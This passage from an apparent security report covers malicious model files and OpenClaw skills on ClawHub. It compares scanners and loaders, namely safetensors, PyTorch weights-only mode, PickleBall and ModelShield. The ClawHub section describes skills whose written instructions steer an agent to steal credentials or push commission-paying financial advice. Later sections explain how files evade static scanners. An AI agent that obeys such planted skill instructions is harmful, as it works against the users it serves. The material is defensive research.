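Hosts say they receive too much to review, but Apple receives more, at least by one measure. It gets 9.1 million submissions a year, or about 25,000 a day, nearly four times the 6,600 new repositories a day on Hugging Face. Apple has said its review team has more than 500 people. If the team is still about that size, each reviewer handles about 75 submissions per working day, or one every six minutes, with software doing much of the reviewing.

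The comparison understates how hard Apple's kind of review would be for Hugging Face, for two reasons. Apple's figure includes updates, while the Hugging Face figure leaves out new commits to old repositories, and a host that reviewed only the first version would be open to the same bait-and-switch that Apple sees. Apple also collects developer fees and a commission on sales, whereas anyone can publish a model for free. A host would need another source of money to pay hundreds of reviewers, and running every model to watch its behaviour would take a great deal of computing time. Volume is a weaker objection to notarisation, which involves no reviewers.

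The second reply is that review shuts people out. Under 1% of Android installs come from unregistered apps, but Help Net Security points out that this share still matters to the developers of those apps. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, has campaigned against Google's developer verification, partly because it covers nearly all Android phones. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) reports that, by F-Droid's count, phones certified by Google make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

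An AI host has far less reach than that. A researcher whom Hugging Face turned away could publish on another host or a personal website, and people could load the model just as before. Review by one host would therefore restrict openness less than Android's rule does, but it would also protect fewer people, because an attacker could move just as easily. Review would be most likely to deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous and students who would not pay a fee to share a class project.

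The third reply is that a reviewer would have less to go on with a model file than with an app. An app declares the permissions it requests, so a reviewer can ask whether an email sorter needs the camera. A model file has no such declaration, so the reviewer of a pickle file has to work out from its instructions what it will do. Hosts could require some declarations, such as a reason for including custom code, but nothing on the user's computer would enforce them.

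The fourth reply is that people usually open models without any sandbox. Phones contain most of the bad apps that app stores miss, but a bad pickle file that a host let through could read everything the user can read. Opponents of review therefore want to put the effort into isolating models on the user's machine. Ahl's argument supports review, since a check is worth more when a bad upload can do more harm. Both can be right, because a check before release reduces the number of bad files and isolation reduces the damage from those that remain, though a host can provide only the check.

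### ClawHub since February 2026

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that can run commands, manage files and send messages for its user. People extend it with skills, which are folders of written instructions for the agent and sometimes scripts, and publish them on a site called ClawHub. ClawHub began much like a model host, where anyone could publish with little checking.

Attackers began uploading malicious skills within weeks. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, a count it later raised to 824. The total of 1,184 comes from a list that the Chinese security company Antiy had compiled by 5 February. VirusTotal (2026) examined just over 3,000 skills and found hundreds with malicious characteristics, including 314 from a single publisher. Many of the malicious skills posed as productivity tools and installed programs that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

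Later that month ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal. The process, as OpenClaw described it, worked as follows:

1. ClawHub packed the skill into one archive and computed its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change.
2. It looked up the hash in VirusTotal's database and used the existing verdict if there was one.
3. Otherwise it uploaded the whole skill, and an AI model from Google read the instructions and scripts and summarised what they did.
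4. ClawHub approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones.
5. It scanned all active skills again every day.

OpenClaw contrasted this scan with VirusTotal's work for Hugging Face, which it said relied on looking up hashes. A hash lookup finds nothing if the file is new. OpenClaw also blocked downloads, which went further than Hugging Face's labels. But the scan ran after the skill was published, so it was not review before release.

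OpenClaw warned that the scan was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can include plain-language instructions to do something harmful, which have no virus signature. That limit matters a lot on ClawHub, where only about 10% of skills included code files at the end of May and the rest consisted of instructions and other text.

ClawHub removed the skills from the first wave or marked them as malicious, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then examined the market between February and May and found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked. Two delivered programs that steal data from Macs, and one of those had a "Pass" from ClawHub's audit even though it used the same kind of lure as more than 300 skills in the first wave. A third contained a file too large for many scanners to process. JFrog had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available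 in mid-May. The last two used the agents to make money for their publishers, one by steering financial advice towards links that paid a commission and the other by pooling users' cryptocurrency in a scheme that favoured its operator.

ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 did not claim to have found every bad skill, so finding only five in a market of that size is little evidence of how many others there were. The skill that stayed up for two months after a public disclosure is more worrying, because it had already been detected.

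*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by people at OpenClaw and Nvidia, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May. VirusTotal looked mainly for known malware, a second scanner searched for dangerous patterns in code and text, and Nvidia's SkillSpector assessed whether a skill's instructions gave the agent risky powers. An AI judge then gave a verdict based on all three results and information about the publisher.

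| Verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by no scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

The 73% in the last row is not a reliable estimate of the share of malicious skills that VirusTotal catches. The judge is a language model that was given VirusTotal's result, and people did not check its verdicts for this dataset. Any malicious skill that both VirusTotal and the judge missed appears in the table as clean. The figures are better evidence that the scanners look for different things. Only 468 skills were flagged by all three, and no two scanners agreed on more than about a tenth of the skills that either one flagged.

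Blocking everything a scanner flagged would also have been impractical. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills, many of them for powers that a useful skill needs. One clean skill with the highest possible risk score copies meeting notes to the user's own files, as its description says. A Roku remote control written by a known OpenClaw maintainer received a suspicious verdict because its description did not properly disclose some of the ways it could send commands.

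In June ClawHub began running its checks before publication instead of after. According to OpenClaw, each new version must now pass the scanners and the AI judge to appear in the catalogue, and it comes with a card listing its publisher and the scan results. ClawHub handles thousands of new versions a day without a person approving each one. Having people review only the suspicious ones would take about 16 full-time staff, assuming 2,000 versions a day, the same share of suspicious verdicts as in May, and ten minutes for each review.

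The new arrangement still has gaps. Koc and colleagues described cryptographic signing as only a proposal. Also in June, Underhill (2026) reported in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* that someone could register a publisher name that users would associate with another organisation. The site now has a procedure for organisations to claim such names.

By late November the audit page combined results from SkillSpector, the AI judge and A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* does not include VirusTotal in that list or explain whether ClawHub has stopped using it. Unfinished audits can be marked "Pending", so visitors may still see some releases before the checks are complete.

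One ClawHub rule is closer to app store review than anything Hugging Face does. ClawHub rejected skills containing compiled Python files because A.I.G could not yet inspect them, and it kept the rule until Tencent supplied a fix. Few publishers have a good reason to include compiled files in a skill, so the rule blocked few legitimate uploads. The same rule for pickle files on Hugging Face would block many ordinary models.

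Unit 42's search and the study of the three scanners both ended in May, before the checks moved ahead of publication. They show how well scanning after release worked, but no one has yet measured the effect of the change.

Neither arrangement removes skills that people have already installed. TechRadar reported in *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* that attackers on another market, skills.sh, copied popular skills, waited until the harmless copies had gathered downloads, and then added instructions to steal passwords and keys. One family of skills reached 1.7 million installs, though this isn't the number of people who installed them. Vercel, which runs the site, and Microsoft removed the skills, but anyone who had installed one had to delete it by hand.

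### App stores and AI hosts, step by step

ClawHub's entries combine its announcements with its November 2026 documentation, including OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, which covers reports, bans and appeals.

| Step | Google Play and App Store | Hugging Face | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Required, with a fee | An account; optional badge for organisations | An account; no verified identity when the attacks began |
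| Signing | Required | Optional, for commits | Proposed in mid-2026 |
| Automated analysis | Before release | After release | Before release since June 2026 |
| Human review | Before release, with help from software | Not required before release | For disputes and appeals |
| Permissions | Declared by the app, enforced by the phone | None declared for model files | Publishers should declare them; the audit compares them with the skill's purpose |
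| Sandbox | Built into the phone | None on the user's computer | Optional, and off by default in February 2026 |
| Later checks | Repeated, in the store and on Android phones | Documented only for new commits | Daily rescans announced in February 2026 |
| Response to a bad upload | Removal from the store; the phone can also block or delete installed copies | Warning label, or the repository disabled | Download blocked, listing hidden or account banned |

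## Taking executable code out of model files

Scanners and reviewers have to judge code that a stranger put into a file. Others would rather leave the code out. If a weights file can hold only numbers, nobody needs to work out what it will do when it opens, and scanners have no harmless code to flag by mistake. Hugging Face partly shares this view. In EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face and two partners conceded that for existing PyTorch files "the best we can do is flag suspicious-looking files".

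A publisher can keep executable code out of a model's weight files by saving them in safetensors. A user who has only a pickle file can open it with a loader that blocks most function calls.

### A safetensors file, byte by byte

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. *Crate safetensors*, its documentation for the library that reads and writes the format, describes a file in three parts. The first 8 bytes give the header's length as a whole number. The header follows in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values, and lists each table of numbers with its name, type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the numbers.

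Take a file with a single table, `w`, which has 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. As 32-bit numbers, the entries take 4 bytes each, or 16 bytes in all. The header reads:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

That is 57 characters at one byte each, so the whole file is 8 + 57 + 16 = 81 bytes long.

| Bytes | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 57 | Length of the header |
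| 8–64 | The line of text above | Name, type, shape and position of the table |
| 65–72 | 1, 2 | Top row |
| 73–80 | 3, 4 | Bottom row |

The offsets count from the start of the data, and the second one marks the position just after the table's last byte. If the file also had a table with two rows and three columns, that table would take 24 bytes and its offsets would be 16 and 40.

To load the file, a program reads the length and the header, sets aside memory for a 2 by 2 table and copies the 16 bytes into it. It never looks up or calls a function chosen by the file, which is the step that makes pickle dangerous. If an attacker named the table after a Python function, the program would use that name only as a label.

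The library also rejects some malformed files. The header cannot exceed 100 MB, so an attacker cannot overload the reader with a huge one, and the tables must fill the data area without gaps or overlaps. The library does not check the numbers in the tables, which may include infinities. Its small size leaves fewer places for bugs. Hugging Face puts it at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, the format used by older Keras files.

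Safetensors is also fast. Since the header gives every table's position, a program can read one table without the others. When Hugging Face loaded BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics chips, the format cut the loading time from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

### The 2023 audit

EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models, hired Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors library, and two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, list ten problems: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one they could not rate. EleutherAI reported that the auditors found no critical flaw that let a file run code.

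The most notable problem was that the library accepted extra data after the last table. Someone could therefore build a file that was valid both as safetensors and as another format, such as a ZIP archive, and two programs could read it as two different models. A host's scanner might check one model while the user loaded the other. Hugging Face fixed this by requiring the header to account for every byte of data.

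The unrated problem was in the tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. The tool has to open the pickle file first, which can run any code inside it. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer described how an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's public conversion service this way, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025). The converted file is safer to open than the original, but whoever runs the converter still risks running malicious code in the original.

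Hugging Face did not take all of the auditors' advice. They recommended that a future version drop JSON, because programs resolve its ambiguities differently, for example when two tables have the same name. In 2026 the header was still JSON. The documentation now forbids duplicate names but warns that some other readers may not enforce the rule. The audit lasted one week and covered one version of one library, and other programs also read the format. Still, the worst problems it found were much less serious than pickle's.

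### Weights-only loading

PyTorch's weights-only mode keeps the pickle format but blocks functions outside a short allowlist. PyTorch added it as an option in late 2022 and began warning in version 2.4 that it would become the default. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers, describes the old default as inherently unsafe and cites an attack on large computing clusters by an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Weights-only mode became the default for ordinary users in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, according to *Weekly Project News*.

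The change protects people who don't know about the setting, unless something turns it off for them. The text-processing library flair turns it off because its models use functions that are not on PyTorch's list. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files, and found that 15.4% had at least one file that would not load in weights-only mode. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

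The blocked files used only 36 functions outside the list, many of them from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. Users can add functions to the list, but they have to decide whether each one is safe, and many will find it easier to switch the protection off.

### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to avoid that choice. It makes a separate list for each kind of model by analyzing the source code of the library the model belongs to.

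The analysis starts from the library's definition of the model. It collects the types of object the model contains, then the types inside those, until it finds nothing new. It also collects the functions the library uses to rebuild each object. This produces a list of what a file may look up and a much shorter list of what it may call. For YOLOv11, a popular library for recognising objects in images, the lists have 1,816 and 61 entries. The analysis takes about 14 seconds for a typical library and needs repeating only when the library changes.

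PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle loader. When a file refers to something that is not on the first list, PickleBall supplies an empty stand-in and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. A model can therefore load even if it contains a leftover training record that PickleBall doesn't recognise.

The researchers tried it on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious files. Scanners had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. PickleBall and weights-only mode both blocked all 84. They differed in how many harmless models they loaded:

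| Library | Harmless models tested | Loaded by weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (speech) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Twelve others | 157 | 157 | 155 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall failed on about 20% of the harmless models, but 44 of its 51 failures came from the two YOLO libraries, whose files refer to the same code by inconsistent names. It loaded 182 of the 189 models from other libraries, or 96%. The overall failure rate depends heavily on which models the researchers picked, so it poorly predicts the failure rate across Hugging Face.

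PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, but each of them called functions that have no place in a model, which is what an allowlist should stop. An attacker who knew the allowlist might try to do damage with only the permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack, but they leave open whether one is possible. PickleBall isn't yet a finished product, since they had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis worked properly.

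### How many models still use pickle

Kellas and colleagues also tracked file formats on Hugging Face at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. They counted only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month (2,296 at the start and 16,661 at the end) and identified formats by file extension. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained pickle files. Those that did had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month in total, and the number was rising. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle, as did more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel.

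The 2.1 billion figure overstates how often people open pickle files. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also contained safetensors files, which Hugging Face's transformers library uses when it can. The other 400 million or so, from repositories with only pickle files, are a better measure of the danger. The rise is also weak evidence of a return to pickle, because the number of repositories counted grew sevenfold.

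Some of the remaining pickle files are by-products. Large language models such as LLaMA-4, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-R1 were released in safetensors format, but people who adapt them often publish the result with an extra pickle file that records the training settings. Someone who only wants to run the model doesn't need to open that file.

Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that existed before safetensors, contained a model file and had changed in 2024. Only 418 of the 4,889 commits to model files added safetensors, and 95.7% of those merged a copy made by Hugging Face's conversion tool. Of the repositories that converted, 98.7% also kept the old PyTorch files.

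Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, and it then sends the owner a proposed change to accept or ignore. Across about 35,000 repositories, 83.5% of the proposals were still open and owners had accepted 13.9%. Many of the requests came from strangers, so some owners may never have looked at them. Other owners tried the new file and reported that it crashed or performed worse. Safetensors should store the same numbers, but it differs from PyTorch in how it handles weights shared by two parts of a model, which may explain some of these reports. One developer wrote that the point of the format was faster loading, not "precaution".

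The trend since then seems to favour safetensors, though the newer evidence is thinner. In April 2026 Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it the default format on the site, used by "tens of thousands of models". A supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* calls it a de facto standard. Neither announcement gives the format's share of models or downloads, and tens of thousands would be a small part of the more than 3 million models on Hugging Face.

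Hugging Face is also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch can save models as safetensors. If that became the default, most new PyTorch models would contain no pickle, even if their publishers gave no thought to security.

### Models with new designs

Critics of safetensors usually object that it cannot describe a new kind of model, so anyone who invents one still has to publish Python code with the weights. Digregorio and colleagues write that formats that store only numbers "merely shift the trust problem" to that code.

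The shift still helps, because Python files are usually short and much easier to read than the instructions inside a pickle. Once a widely used library includes the new design, later models of the same kind need no code of their own, so one review by the library's maintainers can serve thousands of repositories. A format without code would also have spared most owners, whose models are ordinary, from publishing pickles needlessly.

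Keras and Skops, Hugging Face's library for saving scikit-learn models, try to avoid the problem by describing the whole model as text, which the loading software turns back into working objects. The loading flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found, six in all, were in these two libraries:

- Keras accepted descriptions that named functions from outside the library. Its developers added an allowlist of trusted modules. The researchers then got past that list by reusing Keras's own functions, and the developers narrowed it further.
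- For older Keras files, the library ignored safe mode without telling the user. Google's security team declined to treat this as a security flaw because it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough. The Keras team fixed it anyway, in version 3.11.3.
- Skops asks users to approve unfamiliar types before loading. In two cases the type it checked differed from the one it used, and its developers made the two match. In a third, one of its functions silently switched to a pickle-based loader, which now requires the user's permission.

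All six now have fixes, but Google's team told the researchers that "models are code" and that a truly safe mode of this kind isn't possible in Python. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how much a file can express, whatever its format. By that standard, safetensors is safer than Keras because its files can describe much less. Keras can store a complete model in one file, which is convenient but carries some of that risk.

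### Old models

Old models make it hard for a host to ban pickle. Many owners no longer maintain their repositories, and a ban would break programs that load pickle files by name. The host could convert the models itself, but it would have to open millions of untrusted files in isolated machines, as HiddenLayer's work shows, and somebody would have to check that the converted models gave the same results.

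A host could require safetensors for new uploads of plain weights and leave old repositories alone, or it could warn only about pickle files that weights-only mode refuses. In Kellas and colleagues' sample, about 85% of popular repositories with only pickle files would avoid that warning. A warning on the other 15% would be more informative than one on nearly every such repository. Less popular models may trigger the warning more often, but nobody counted them.

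### Flaws in the loading software

Even a harmless format needs a program to read it, and the restrictions in that program can fail. PyTorch's weights-only mode has had at least two serious flaws. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* describes a researcher's 2025 report showing that a malicious file could run code even with the setting on. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.6. A bug report at Debian, a version of Linux, describes another flaw, which let a malformed file corrupt the computer's memory and perhaps run code that way. PyTorch fixed that one in version 2.10.0.

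The flaw that drew the most attention in June 2026 was in Hugging Face's transformers library. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), an attacker could run code through a model's configuration file without any warning, even when the user had set `trust_remote_code` to false. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on computers that also had an add-on package called kernels. Because the attack did not involve the weights, it could also have come from a repository whose weights were all in safetensors.

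Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw, reported it to Hugging Face in February. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 on 4 March by keeping values from the configuration file away from the vulnerable code and asking for consent before loading outside kernels. Pluto published the details three months later. It estimates that the affected versions were downloaded 232 million times, but this figure includes repeated automatic installations, and many of the computers that installed them would not have had the kernels package.

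Other reports from the same months describe similar problems. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a second flaw in transformers that let a model's files override the user's choice for one type of model. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that Hugging Face fixed three more flaws in May, all in Diffusers, its library for image generators. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder case from September, in which transformers saved a repository's code on the user's computer before asking for consent but did not run it without permission.

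These flaws are more a reason not to rely on a setting for protection than a reason to avoid safetensors. They arose because the libraries can fetch and run code from a repository, so a mistake can always let that code run when it shouldn't. A loader without this feature could not fail in this way, but it also couldn't run the newest model designs.

Software fixes help only people who install them. After Keras 3.9 fixed the first vulnerability in safe mode, Digregorio and colleagues checked Keras downloads and found that versions from 2023 were still more popular than most newer ones.

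## How well scanners tell malicious model files from harmless ones

A host that publishes files before scanning them depends on its scanners to catch dangerous files before many people open them. Scanners miss some malicious files and flag some harmless ones. Either mistake is easy to avoid if you accept more of the other, since a scanner could catch every malicious file by flagging every file. A detection rate therefore means little unless the same test also counts false alarms.

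Most tests include three free static scanners: Picklescan, which Hugging Face runs on pickle files; Protect AI's ModelScan, which scans pickles as well as Keras and TensorFlow models; and Trail of Bits' Fickling, which scans pickles. One test also includes ModelAudit, which scans several formats.

### One function, two uses

Python's `getattr` function fetches part of an object by name. A harmless model file for recognising objects in images may use it to fetch the step that processes a picture, while a malicious file could use it to fetch a function that runs commands. A scanner that checks only function names has to flag both files or neither.

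Risky functions are used harmlessly far more often than maliciously. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched models and dataset scripts on Hugging Face for such functions and found 4,639 cases, of which 91% were `getattr`. They checked what the `getattr` calls fetched and found no attack.

Flagging the name anyway produces false warnings. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, collected pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of the 8,859 files with a scan result, the site labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found them harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, the image-recognition library, which needs `getattr` to rebuild its models. These repositories had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and an attack there would probably not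 last long, so the "unsafe" label may be right more often on obscure uploads. But the site puts a "caution" label on about a third of popular pickle files, so that label does little to help visitors judge whether a file is malicious.

Denylists miss attacks too. Anyone can publish a Python package, and many packages contain a function that runs commands. *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) used such packages to hide attack code in 1,000 harmless models. Picklescan and ModelScan each caught 44 of them. The scanners' developers can add a package to their lists once they hear of it, but an attacker can then pick another.

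A model file can also be dangerous because of what it loads. JFrog found a model on Hugging Face that the site's scanners had marked safe, even though loading it fetched a second, malicious model. The first file contained nothing that scanners usually list as dangerous.

Fickling's default allowlist permits only a few functions built into Python, while ordinary models need many from machine-learning libraries. In tests by Qin and colleagues, Fickling flagged more than 99% of harmless files.

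### Files that scanners cannot read

A model file is often an archive that contains a pickle. PyTorch and each scanner use different code to find that pickle. If a scanner's result differs from PyTorch's, the scanner may examine the wrong data or fail to scan a file that loads normally. Qin and colleagues tested Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling on seven published examples of this mismatch, and none of the three could analyze any of them.

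CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* describes two malicious models that researchers reported in February 2025. Picklescan had missed them, partly because it could not properly read damaged pickle files. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner's handling of such files.

Digregorio and colleagues found that Protect AI's scanner reported "No issue" for formats it did not support, while JFrog's reported "not a model". None of the scanners on Hugging Face supported Skops, the format that Hugging Face promotes for scikit-learn models. Someone who saw "No issue" next to a Skops file would reasonably assume that a scanner had checked it.

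General antivirus programs can miss malicious model files. Nambiar and colleagues uploaded five known malicious models to VirusTotal, and none of its 64 engines flagged any of them. Picklescan detects such files easily.

### How ModelShield watches a model run

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe ModelShield, a runtime analysis tool that tracks system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Malicious code needs system calls to steal a file or contact a server, whichever Python functions it uses.

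Recording system calls is the easy part. Loading a harmless model can produce thousands of them, as PyTorch starts up, reads its own libraries and checks the hardware. In an earlier study that flagged models for suspicious calls, 84% of the flagged models were false alarms, according to Ali and Case. ModelShield therefore tries to establish which calls the model caused:

1. It works out the file's format, picks a prepared software environment that can load it, and makes up an input, such as a random image for an image model.
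2. It wraps the library functions that load and run models. When one of these functions starts, the wrapper gives the current thread (the strand of the program doing the work) an identifying number and a label, either "loading" or "execution".
3. A monitor in the core of the operating system records each system call, together with the number and label of the thread that made it. If the model starts other threads or programs, they inherit both.
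4. A classifier compares the calls in each phase with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. In one pattern, the model opens a file containing a private key, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data.

ModelShield's classifier generally raises a warning only after a harmful result. It does not flag a model that reads a sensitive file and then does nothing with it, because ordinary software sometimes reads such files for good reasons. It also checks that the steps are related, for example by comparing the number of bytes the model read with the number it sent.

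### The 41 malicious models

Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face and all in pickle or formats that build on it. In 22 of them, the harmful code ran during loading. In the other 19, it ran only when a program used the loaded object, so a monitor that stopped after loading would have missed it. Ali and Case also report in a conference poster, *The Model Is the Malware*, that they confirmed every detection by hand.

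They then ran the static scanners on the same 41 files:

| Scanner | Found | Main reasons for misses |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | Functions missing from its denylist; formats it cannot read |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | The same |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | Pickles inside archives or compressed files |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | It hung on three files and gave no verdict |

Hugging Face's own labels did worse than any of these. When ModelShield found the models, the site had flagged six of them and some of the files in a seventh. It had not flagged the other 34, although many had been online for more than a week. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, which caught 23 when the researchers ran it themselves. The paper does not explain why the site flagged fewer. The site may have been running older rules, or it may have shown a milder label that the researchers did not count.

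Few of the 41 were real attacks. Ali and Case describe two as real-world malware. One would have given an outsider control of the victim's computer, and the other collected details about the computer and sent them to outside servers. Another 36 have names that present them as tests, demonstrations or ways around a scanner. The purpose of the remaining three is unclear, but one only runs a command that creates an empty file. Names are weak evidence, since an attacker can call a file anything, and one of the two real attacks had "test" in its name. Still, 35 of the 41 had no downloads when ModelShield found them, which suggests that most of the uploaders were not trying hard to reach victims.

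Twenty-four of the names include the word "bypass", and nine of those also mention ModelScan. People apparently made these files to get past static scanners, so the scanners would probably do better against a random sample of attacks. The low rates in the table are a better guide to how scanners would do against a careful attacker, who can run the same free scanners on a file before uploading it.

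The scan found no malicious models on ModelScope or Kaggle, perhaps because researchers prefer to post their demonstrations on Hugging Face. At Hugging Face's overall rate, the 40,000 models from those two sites would have included about 16 malicious ones. If only the two real attacks on Hugging Face are counted, the expected number is less than one. The scan therefore provides little evidence that ModelScope and Kaggle are safer.

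### What ModelShield misses

ModelShield caught all 41 files, so its score on them is 100% by definition. For a fairer check, Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together the scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading software before their harmful code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing more. Eight files are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result suggests that the full scan missed some malicious models too.

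ModelShield did much worse on the files that Kellas and colleagues had used to test PickleBall. It caught 47 of the 84 that they classed as malicious and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. The 37 misses had several causes:

- 23 ran but did nothing harmful. Sixteen only printed text, and four wrote a file to a harmless location.
- Five needed Python packages that were not installed, and ModelShield caught all five once the researchers added the packages.
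- Four were written for Windows, whereas ModelShield runs on Linux.
- Four had faults or missing files that stopped them from working.
- One was harmless and had the wrong label.

Whether the 23 count as misses depends on what the scanner is for. A file that prints "hacked" does no damage. But a host would probably want to know about it, because it shows that the uploader can run code on other people's machines, and a later commit could replace the message with something worse.

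Like any runtime analysis, ModelShield can miss code that waits for a certain date or input. The tool also limited each file to 5 GB and five minutes. Because of these limits, Ali and Case recommend using static scanning as well.

Zero false alarms among 252 harmless files is a good result, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence). The paper does not report whether the scan of 145,000 models produced other false warnings.

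Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August. It scanned 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, two of which were again real attacks. Assuming the two scans do not overlap, they found four real attacks in about 329,000 models.

### Earlier counts

The main earlier count comes from Zhao and colleagues, who built a tool called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial company. MalHug extracts code from model files and dataset scripts without running it, then traces how data moves through the code, for example from a saved password to a network connection. Zhao's team found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800, and nine malicious dataset scripts. Here too, some of the 91 were demonstrations by researchers.

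The rate in spring 2026 was three times as high, at about one in 2,600. This does not show that attacks became more common, because MalHug looked at everything still online in July 2024, after Hugging Face had years to remove bad uploads, whereas ModelShield looked at recent uploads. The two tools also detect different things.

Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* (2024) gives a much larger number. The company scanned more than 400,000 models with ModelScan and found 3,354 that used functions capable of running code. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe. That figure is better evidence of a gap in coverage than of malware. Hugging Face's pickle scanner did not read Keras or TensorFlow files at the time, and a model may have a good reason to run code, as the `getattr` example shows. Protect AI used the finding to promote its own product, Guardian.

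### Why the same scanner scores differently

Three research groups have tested overlapping sets of scanners since late 2025 and got very different results. Ali and Case used the 336 files from the PickleBall collection. Qin and colleagues used 1,051 files, including nearly all of those 336, and Nambiar and colleagues used 4,050. DynaHug and DITTO are the last two groups' own tools. Each cell in the table gives the share of malicious files that a scanner missed, then the share of harmless files that it flagged.

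| Scanner | 336 files | 1,051 files | 4,050 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 11% / 6% | 8% / 5% | 47% / 0% |
| PickleScan | 6% / 6% | 0% / 29% | 47% / 0% |
| Fickling | 98% / 100% | 1% / over 99% | 0% / 100% |
| ModelAudit | 2% / 36% | not tested | not tested |
| DynaHug | 0% / 100% | not tested | 0.7% / under 0.1% |
| ModelShield | 44% / 0% | not tested | not tested |
| DITTO | not tested | 0% / 0.7% | not tested |

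The 47% miss rate in the last column depends on the mix of files in the test. Of the 2,025 malicious files, 1,000 used little-known packages that PickleScan and ModelScan mostly don't cover. Another 1,000 used attacks from the MalHug collection, and both scanners caught all of them. With few files of the first kind, the miss rate would have been close to zero.

The 0% false-alarm rate is also weak evidence that Picklescan rarely flags harmless files. When choosing harmless files for the test, Nambiar and colleagues left out models that Hugging Face had flagged. Hugging Face uses Picklescan, so this probably removed most of the files on which Picklescan would raise a false alarm.

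PickleScan's false alarm rate is 6% in the first test and 29% in the second, partly because the second test includes the 21 files that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled "unsafe" and hundreds that it had failed to scan. But even on nearly the same harmless files, the first group counted 16 false alarms, while the second group's figures imply about 95. Perhaps only one group counted warnings about unknown functions as alarms.

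Fickling produced opposite results on malicious files. Ali and Case report that it failed to read PyTorch archives, while in the other two tests it flagged nearly everything, including the harmless files. Either way, a host could not use it to decide which uploads to block.

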